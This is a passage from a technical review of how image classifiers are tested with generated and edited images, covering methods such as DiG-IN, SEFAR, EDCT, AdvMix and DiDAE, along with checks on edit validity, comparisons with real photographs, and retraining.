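PromptAttack compares groups of unrelated pictures instead of an image and its edited copy, so it can't show how the classifier would have labelled the same minivan in another colour. Its results also depend on how faithfully the generator follows the prompt. When Metzen and colleagues planted known errors in a car classifier, tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5 revealed them far more reliably than tests with two newer versions, which followed the prompts less closely.

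### DiG-IN: searching without a prompt for the failure

A list of prompts can reveal only failures that someone has thought to describe. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024), in *DiG-IN*, therefore let the classifiers guide the diffusion model. They start from a prompt such as "a photograph of a wooden spoon" and search for an image x that maximises

p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where p_f and p_g are the probabilities that two classifiers give to the class y. The search adjusts the starting noise and the numerical form of the text at every step, so it can reach settings that correspond to no actual words.

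One of the classifiers used CLIP to choose the class name that best fitted the picture, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The images on which they disagreed most showed that the CLIP classifier was matching pictures to parts of the class names. It called a waffle a "waffle iron", a stone bridge a "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table a "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs that produced the same errors. The CLIP classifier also called 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set steel arch bridges (7 images, if the class has the usual 50).

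They describe such failures as hard to put into words, but they found the real photographs by searching for phrases like "a spoon on a wooden table". The hard part was thinking of the phrase, and the method's search solved that. The method's main limitation is that it misses any mistake both classifiers make, since they don't disagree. It also needs access to the classifiers' internals.

DiG-IN can also make controlled edits by penalising changes to a chosen region. Augustin and colleagues used this to test a neuron that earlier researchers had labelled spurious for the class "fiddler crab". Reducing the neuron's activation removed the sand from two photographs while mostly preserving the crabs. The classifier's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.04 on one and from 0.86 to 0.16 on the other.

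### SEFAR: a list with open slots

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, August 2026) combines a written list of features with room for unlisted ones. The tool tests a network against a requirement, such as "if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the car must not accelerate". The part about the vehicle is the precondition, and the rest is the postcondition.

SEFAR starts from images on which the network N meets the requirement, and edits features that the precondition does not depend on. For an edited image x′, the rule is

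if precondition(x′) is true, then postcondition(N(x′)) must be true

Repainting the vehicle ahead leaves the precondition true, so accelerating would be a failure, but if the edit removed the vehicle, accelerating could be correct. The precondition therefore serves the same purpose as label validity in a classifier test.

The tester arranges the features in trees:

VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)

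Type = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)

Color = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)

"Or" allows several branches to apply at once, and "xor" allows only one. The underscore is an open slot for features the tester has not listed.

In the driving example, the search worked like this:

1. The editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, replaced the vehicle ahead, making ten versions of each of 100 images.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared the failing images with their originals and reported whether the vehicle's colour or type had changed.
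3. The editor went back to the originals and changed only the colour or only the type.
4. The vision-language model looked for the listed colours in the new failures and then, because the slot was open, for any other differences.
5. A clustering program grouped similar descriptions, such as "Blue" and "Dark Blue", and kept the largest groups as possible causes.
6. The editor repainted the vehicles in each of the suspected colours, to measure how often each one caused a failure.

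The colour teal came out of this process, although it was not in the tester's tree. The discovery is real but modest, because teal lies between blue and green, which were both in the tree. Mozumder and colleagues also do not include teal among the features with the highest failure rates, so its failure rate was probably no more than about 10%.

The last step is essential because the grouping covers only failures, not how often the editor produced each colour. Blue accounted for 69% of the grouped image pairs, but when the editor repainted vehicles on request, blue caused failures in only 11.3% of tests and green in 39.7%. If these rates also held in the earlier round and each vehicle had one colour, the editor must have painted at least about eight blue vehicles for every green one.

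### SEFAR's failure rates and preconditions

Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving network trained on simulated images, an object detector for a NASA rover, and a network that finds large rocks in pictures of Mars. About 16.3% of the tests revealed a failure. The table gives the main results for driving and Mars.

| Requirement | What the edit changed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle close ahead: do not accelerate | green vehicle | 39.7% |
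| | green truck | 25.5% |
| | blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| | truck | 10.5% |
| Green light, no vehicle close ahead: accelerate | whole background | 63.7% |
| | lighting | 19.2% |
| Leftmost lane, not in an intersection: do not steer left | whole background | 90.3% |
| | lighting | 29.1% |
| | traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | lighting and pole | 51.3% |
| Vehicle close on the left: do not steer left | whole background | 85.6% |
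| Large rocks on Mars: label them | dust storm | 2.4% |
| | strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

For the vehicle ahead, failures became more common further down the tree, where the instructions were more specific. This is probably because a general instruction to replace the vehicle mostly produced vehicles that didn't cause failures. For backgrounds, by contrast, the failure rate dropped sharply when the editor changed only natural or only man-made features. A new background can change the trees, buildings and light all at once.

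Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combining changes amplifies a network's weaknesses, but their figures give only weak support for this. If lighting and the traffic-light pole caused failures independently, changing both would cause failures in about 48% of tests, close to the observed 51.3%. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general.

The high failure rates for whole-background edits also need a control like the one in LANCE, where Prabhu and colleagues regenerated the pictures without an edit. The driving network learned from simulated images, so it may fail on edited images simply because they look less like the simulator's. Background edits caused no failures under the rule against accelerating towards a vehicle, but a network that slows down whenever a picture looks unfamiliar would also pass that test.

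Automatic checks found that 93.4% of the edited images kept the precondition (91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the rover and 99.7% for Mars). The green-light requirement had the lowest rates, with 84.3% for whole backgrounds, 80.5% for natural features and 71.4% for tree density. Mozumder and colleagues looked at some of these images and concluded that the checks were too strict. Even if the checks were right and every rejected image was among the failures, about 48% of the whole-background tests would still be valid failures (the 63.7% that failed minus the 15.7% that were rejected).

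The traffic-light pole is a more doubtful case because the requirement applies only outside intersections, and adding a traffic light can make a stretch of road look like an intersection. Some of those failures may therefore come from edits that changed whether the requirement applied.

SEFAR found no failures when it edited the background for four of the driving requirements, or when it used general instructions to edit the surface or the weather on Mars. But the general weather instruction had mostly produced strong winds, which the network handled well, and failures appeared only when the instruction specifically requested dust storms. Mozumder and colleagues did not test more specific edits for the surface or the four backgrounds, so they may have missed similar failures there.

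### Checking an edit before it counts

SEFAR measures how often edits keep the precondition, but not whether the rest of the picture stays the same. The measurements of image editors described earlier suggest that it often changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) checks each edit before using it.

The EDCT method tests whether vision-language models rely on the evidence they cite. In one example, a model identified a sport as rugby because of the oval ball. After the editor replaced the ball with a round one, the model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval. An unchanged answer can be valid if other evidence supports it, but the explanation must not rely on something that is no longer in the image.

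Before asking the question again, EDCT checks the edit:

1. A detector and a segmentation model outline the object that was supposed to change, with a small margin around it.
2. The program aligns the two images, so that a slight shift of the whole picture doesn't count as a change.
3. It marks every pixel where the colour, edges or local structure changed substantially.
4. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did.

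EDCT retries each rejected edit once. About 20% of these edits then pass the check, and EDCT discards the rest. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) presented the first version of the method, which had no such check, in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They listed unintended changes as a concern.

On 128 edits, the automatic check agreed with one human annotator 89.8% of the time and with another 95.3%. These figures are less impressive given that the annotators accepted most of the edits, at least 100 and 112 respectively. A program that accepted every edit would have agreed with them at least 78% and 87.5% of the time.

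The limits are also too loose for a test of one facial attribute. If "add glasses" also thickened the eyebrows or added earrings, far fewer than 30% of the remaining pixels would change, and the edit would pass. The check catches edits that redraw much of the scene, but a tester would still need attribute scores or human judges to catch small unintended changes. Discarding failed edits also limits the test to changes that the editor can make well.

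Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six models that Ding and colleagues tested, was consistent in 60% of cases. Its score fell by 0.06 to 0.08 when they replaced the language model that identified the cited evidence and judged the answers, but changed by only about 0.01 when they replaced the image editor.

### Where an open list still has limits

With an open list, what a test can find is limited less by the tester's imagination and more by the models that make and describe the edits. For teal to appear as an attribute, the editor had to make a vehicle teal, the vision-language model had to name the colour, and the clustering program had to keep it separate from blue and green. If any of these steps had failed, the tester would not have known that the test had missed something.

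A text-guided editor covers the possibilities unevenly when the prompt doesn't specify them. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car" and sorted them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type. At least one combination made up fewer than 1 in 10,000 pictures. When the prompts named the combinations, each made up at least 1 in 200. An open slot can produce features that nobody listed, but a written list tests its own entries much more evenly. In SEFAR's weather test, the editor also produced dust storms reliably only when they were specifically requested.

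Some edits are difficult even with a precise instruction. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026) prompted image models for unusual pictures, such as an animal with a changed number of legs. It reports that the rejected images are consistent with a tendency toward familiar attributes and arrangements, although some were rejected for ambiguity or poor quality.

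Other failures are hard to name. Metzen and colleagues give the example of images that share a geometric layout, and Prabhu and colleagues accept that their method excludes changes that words can't easily express. If a network fails whenever a vehicle appears at a certain angle, a vision-language model may report a difference in colour instead. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes a classifier's spurious features without access to its training data or internals, also depends on finding suitable words for them.

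Researchers can measure how much an open search misses by planting known weaknesses in a classifier. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes 130 recognition systems, each built to rely on a chosen attribute, such as a bird detector that favoured beaches. A language-model agent then proposed possible attributes, generated and edited images to test them, and revised its conclusions when the scores did not fit.

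The agent's descriptions predicted the systems' behaviour less well when the planted attribute contradicted common associations, as in an apron detector that favoured men. Li and colleagues think the language model's learned associations may have limited the attributes it considered. An open list is most needed for finding these unexpected weaknesses, because a tester is also unlikely to list them.

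The agent also tended to stop too early. Li and colleagues built ten more systems that each relied on two attributes. When a system required both, the agent identified both in four of five cases. When either was enough, it identified both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. They suggest a tree-structured search that would make the agent keep looking after it finds one attribute, as StylEx's search does.

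## Checks outside the generator: human judges, real photographs and retraining

Planting weaknesses in a classifier shows how many failures a search misses. A search can also report false failures, where the edit changed the correct label or the classifier handles similar photographs correctly. People can check the labels, tests on real photographs can show whether a failure occurs without a generator, and retraining can show whether correcting the failure helps.

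### What people see in generated tests

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran five test generators on classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change values inside a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as adjustable curves. Each tool made 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which cannot handle photographs. The images were meant to show a five in the digit tasks and a pizza in the ImageNet task.

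Each image then went to two of 220 paid assessors, who said what it showed. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if people can give it any label that belongs to the task. They ask separately whether people still give it the original label, because if a five has turned into a clear six, the image is valid but a classifier that labels it six has not failed. The table gives the share of images that were valid and, among those, the share that kept their label.

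| Tool | Handwritten digits: valid / label kept | House numbers: valid / label kept | ImageNet: valid / label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

About 90% of Sinvad's house-number images looked like house numbers, but only 9% of those were real failures, or about 8% of the total. Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad did poorly partly because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it lets the generator's internal values leave the range seen in training. The pixel tools preserved labels more often on handwritten digits, but the noise they add seldom resembles anything a camera would record.

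The percentages exclude images on which the two assessors disagreed, and these made up 24% to 32% of the house numbers. They were probably the hardest to read, so the true share of real failures may be even lower.

The wording of the question can also affect people's answers. Riccio and Tonella's assessors chose among all ten digits, while Merabishvili and colleagues' annotators only had to confirm or reject the original class, which makes "yes" an easier answer. The annotators did not see the classifier's output or the method used to make each image, so neither could influence them. Realism needs a separate rating, as in Weissl and colleagues' study, because people may recognise an object in a cartoon-like image that is still a poor test of a photograph classifier.

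### Automatic checks

Human checks are slow, so testers have tried to automate them. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) warns that automatic naturalness scores measure different things and may conflict.

Two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, use an autoencoder trained on the same data as the classifier and reject a test image if the autoencoder cannot rebuild it accurately. The validators agreed with human judges 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella considered a good match.

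The counts behind that figure are less encouraging. SelfOracle rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, both valid and invalid. People judged 65 of the other images invalid; SelfOracle accepted all of them, and DAIV rejected only 10. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including incoherent patchworks, because they had learned to reconstruct almost any texture. Their agreement with people was still high because most of the ImageNet images were valid.

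A newer validator, DeepNaQQal, learns from human judgements instead. *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) reused Riccio and Tonella's digit images and labels and collected a larger ImageNet set of 480 images. The researchers added new final layers to a pretrained network and trained them on 70% of the images to predict whether people would call an image valid. The table shows how often each validator's output matched the human judgements on the other 30%. The last column, calculated from Riccio and Tonella's counts, shows the score for accepting every image.

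| Images | DeepNaQQal | Best of six rivals | GPT-5.1 | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 83.4% | 78.2% | 96.0% |
| House numbers | 85.9% | 79.2% | 75.2% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet | 96.1% | 94.7% | 92.2% | – |

On both digit tasks, DeepNaQQal was the only validator that did better than accepting every image, by 2 and 5 percentage points. Most of that lead disappeared when Maryam and colleagues tested it on images from a tool they had left out of its training. Its average accuracy was 96.0% on handwritten digits and 81.9% on house numbers, while accepting every image would have given 95.9% and 81.0%. It caught more invalid images from the worst tools but rejected valid ones from others. A tester with a new editing method would therefore need some human labels for that method's images.

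DeepNaQQal also checks only validity, so it would accept a five that had been changed into a six. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) reports a check closer to label validity. Seven people looked at 699 generated images and said whether each showed the original class, the class a model had predicted, both or neither. An automatic detector also searched the same images for the original object.

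The people and the detector agreed on 521 images, or 75%. The detector rejected 99 images that did contain the object, which discards valid tests. It also accepted 79 that did not, which is worse, because the test can then count a classifier's correct answer as a mistake.

### The same failure in photographs

Photographs can help show whether a tester has identified the right cause of a failure. For example, in *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass". An ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the resulting images, and the grass background appeared to be the cause.

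However, the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's plates were almost all empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass. To separate the effect of the grass from that of the missing food, Vendrow and colleagues built a generator that matches the original data more closely. For each ImageNet class, they learned a new "word", a list of numbers that makes the unchanged diffusion model produce images like the class's training photographs. They then used that word in ordinary prompts.

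With these images, the classifier's accuracy was 90% on plates in general, 75% on plates in grass and 6% on empty plates, so the main cause of the failure was the missing food. Vendrow and colleagues also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and report that the photographs confirmed this. They show predictions for individual photographs but no accuracy rates, so the photographs support this explanation but don't measure how often the failure occurs.

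Vendrow and colleagues filter their generated images with CLIP, setting the cut-off for each class so that it would reject a fifth of ImageNet's own photographs of that class. The filter discarded about 20% of the images set in grass and 40% of those set in water. It removes images that do not show the object, but it may also hide some failures, because it probably removes unusual views of the object, on which classifiers are more likely to fail. Crowdworkers found the requested object and setting more often in the generated images than in Bing search results, and filtering improved both scores.

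Other comparisons with photographs mostly confirm that a failure exists without showing how common it is. In Metzen and colleagues' minivan test, one classifier made six errors on 16 photographs. If those photographs are representative, its true error rate is at least about 15%, far above the 1% on generated images. Augustin and colleagues searched for photographs that matched their failures, so their examples do not show how often those failures occur.

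Photographs can also mislead when two attributes tend to occur together. Balakrishnan and colleagues' matched faces suggested that short hair was a cause of classifier errors, whereas a benchmark of photographs, in which short hair and skin colour were correlated, seemed to point to skin colour. To settle such a disagreement, a tester needs photographs in which the suspected causes vary separately, as food and grass did in the pictures of plates.

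### What retraining can show

Suppose a smile classifier relies partly on makeup. If the tester adds makeup to unsmiling faces, labels them as unsmiling and retrains the classifier on them, the classifier should rely on makeup less. An improvement after retraining suggests that the edits exposed a flaw worth correcting, but the strength of this evidence depends on which images are used to measure the improvement.

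Images from the same generator are the weakest test of a retrained classifier. If every makeup edit leaves a faint smear beside the mouth, the classifier may learn to ignore makeup only when the smear is present. It would then do well on new edits without improving on photographs. This could have happened when Chen and colleagues retrained their eyeglasses detector, since its accuracy improved on generated images but stayed the same on CelebA photographs.

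Improvement on photographs rules out that explanation. It doesn't prove that makeup was the problem, because any extra variety in the training images might have helped. A tester can check this by adding the same number of randomly edited images to the training set of a second copy of the classifier. The evidence that makeup was the problem is stronger if the improvement is greatest among unsmiling people with makeup and smiling people without it, for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

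A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. If 1% of photographs have the feature that causes errors and retraining cuts the error rate on those from 30% to 5%, overall accuracy rises by only a quarter of a percentage point. A gain that small could go unnoticed in an ordinary test set, even though the repair is useful.

### AdvMix: training on the worst styles

In 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues, in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, measured the effect of such training on real photographs. Their method, AdvMix, divides a StyleGAN code into coarse styles, which may affect the label, and fine styles, which they assume do not. For each training photograph, it works as follows:

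1. Find a code that reproduces the photograph.
2. Keep the coarse styles and replace the fine ones with those of a random face.
3. Adjust the fine styles slightly, using gradients, to increase the classifier's error.
4. Stop if the classifier gives the wrong answer, or try another random face, up to five in all.
5. Train the classifier on the resulting image with the original label.

In symbols, training looks for the classifier f that minimises

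average over photographs of [ max over fine styles of loss(f(G(coarse, fine)), label) ]

As a control, Gowal and colleagues trained another classifier with random fine styles and no search. They also tried standard adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to individual pixels. The table gives accuracy on unedited CelebA test photographs. For adversarial training, it shows the result from the milder of two pixel settings.

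| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| Worst-case pixels | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
| Random fine styles | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| Worst-case fine styles (AdvMix) | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

AdvMix reduced errors in classifying smiles by 21%, from 9.78% to 7.71% of photographs. Random styles from the same generator barely helped, so the search seems to have mattered more than the extra images.

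The results do not show which fine styles had misled the classifier. AdvMix can change skin tone, makeup and lighting together, and Gowal and colleagues did not break accuracy down by each of these. Pixel-level training, which edits no named attribute, produced over two fifths of AdvMix's gain on smiles. The table does not show how much results varied between training runs. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of the other three attributes because the attributes are sensitive, so readers cannot check whether changing fine styles leaves those labels unchanged.

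An experiment with a planted shortcut is easier to interpret. Gowal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the digit in training but not in the test. In one version, they used only red, green and blue, and trained the generator on digits that were 99.9% red. A simple classifier trained with random styles then scored 53.56%, because the generator rarely produced other colours. AdvMix, which searches for the worst-case style, found the rare colours and reached 85.00%. When the generator produced all three colours equally often, random styles scored 88.55% and AdvMix 85.07%. Searching for the worst case therefore helps most when the harmful variation is rare but the generator can still produce it.

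### DiDAE: edits along a dictionary of directions

AdvMix does not label what it changes. Bender, Kunz and colleagues presented DiDAE in October 2026 in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. This tool changes one direction at a time and lets a person judge each direction before retraining.

It starts with a frozen foundation model, a large pretrained network such as CLIP that turns an image into a list of numbers z. A dictionary supplies directions v in that space, along with a coefficient c for each one, which records how strongly it is present in the image. The directions can come from labelled attributes or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe each image with a few of many possible directions. An edit changes one coefficient:

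z′ = z + (c′ − c)v

The new value c′ is the highest or lowest that the coefficient reached on a set of validation images, which limits how far the edit can go. A diffusion decoder then generates the edited picture from z′ and a second code that preserves details such as pose and layout. Because the edit needs no gradients, DiDAE made about 14 images per second on CelebA, compared with 0.02 for SCE, the strongest gradient-based alternative.

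To find the directions that matter to a particular classifier, DiDAE narrows them down in stages:

1. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's margin from the coefficients, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The directions with nonzero weights become candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, use the formula to predict whether the edit would flip the classifier.
3. Generate the images for which it predicts a flip, and run the real classifier on them.
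4. Encode each edited image again, and count the flip as verified only if the intended coefficient moved in the intended direction.

The stages after the prediction remove many of the predicted flips. Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut in a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats by training it only on fireboats with a water jet and lifeboats without one. The formula predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction and 309 for a direction automatically named "hertfordshire". After verification, 92 flips remained for the water jet, which ranked first, and 4 for "hertfordshire". But verification shows only that the intended coefficient moved, so other parts of the picture may have changed too.

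In a separate benchmark, Bender and colleagues tested whether a flip also fools a surrogate, a second classifier trained from a new starting point to imitate the first. This should expose edits that exploit quirks of a single network. On a CelebA hair-colour task, 82.7% of DiDAE's flips also fooled the surrogate. For SCE, 96.5% did, even though it often painted masks and textures over the faces. Fooling both classifiers doesn't prove that an edit is meaningful, since the same artificial pattern can fool both.

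### Repairing the classifier

Bender and colleagues rely mainly on retraining for their evidence. A teacher, which can be a person or another classifier, decides whether an edit changed the feature that defines the class. If it did, they discard the image. If it changed only something spurious, they add the image to the training set with its original label. They measure the result on real images, using average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on each combination of class and spurious attribute. The gain is the share of the remaining error that the repair removes:

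gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

For the hair-colour task, the researchers chose training images in which blondness and gender matched the shortcut 98% of the time, and tested on 1,000 balanced photographs. DiDAE's gain averaged 35.5% over four runs, compared with 23.4% for SCE in one run. Every tool supplied the same number of images, so that number does not explain the difference. Part of the gain comes from the teacher, a classifier trained without the shortcut. When the researchers replaced the teacher's verdicts with their own, giving one per direction, the gain in a single run fell from 32.7% to 20.9%.

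Repairing the fireboat classifier improved its accuracy most on images without a water jet, as expected if the original classifier had relied on the jet as a shortcut. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on these images, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with a jet. A general benefit from extra training images would not obviously produce this pattern.

Bender and colleagues also looked for a shortcut that nobody had planted, in a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars. They ranked the 6,144 directions of a public dictionary. The top-ranked direction, automatically named "bin", changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The next two were "tracks", with 40 verified flips, and graffiti, which earlier researchers had reported as a spurious feature of freight cars.

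The edited pictures showed that the "tracks" direction meant a central view down a receding track, often with no car in sight, rather than rails in general. The classifier labeled such an empty track a freight car. This shortcut was a new finding that nobody had to list in advance, but a person had to look at the pictures to learn what the direction meant.

Retraining on the tracks edits raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a gain of 21.6%. This is weak evidence of a repair, because the classifier made very few mistakes before retraining. Among images with tracks, it had misclassified one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Each of the four groups counts for a quarter of the average, so correcting that one freight car would add about 0.9 percentage points (1/28 × 1/4), slightly more than the whole reported improvement.

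Bender and colleagues acknowledge that many of the edits recomposed the whole scene instead of adding tracks to it. If an edit replaces a passenger car with an empty track but the image keeps the label "passenger car", the label is wrong. Training on such images could cancel the shortcut by also linking tracks to passenger cars, without teaching the classifier to look at the car.
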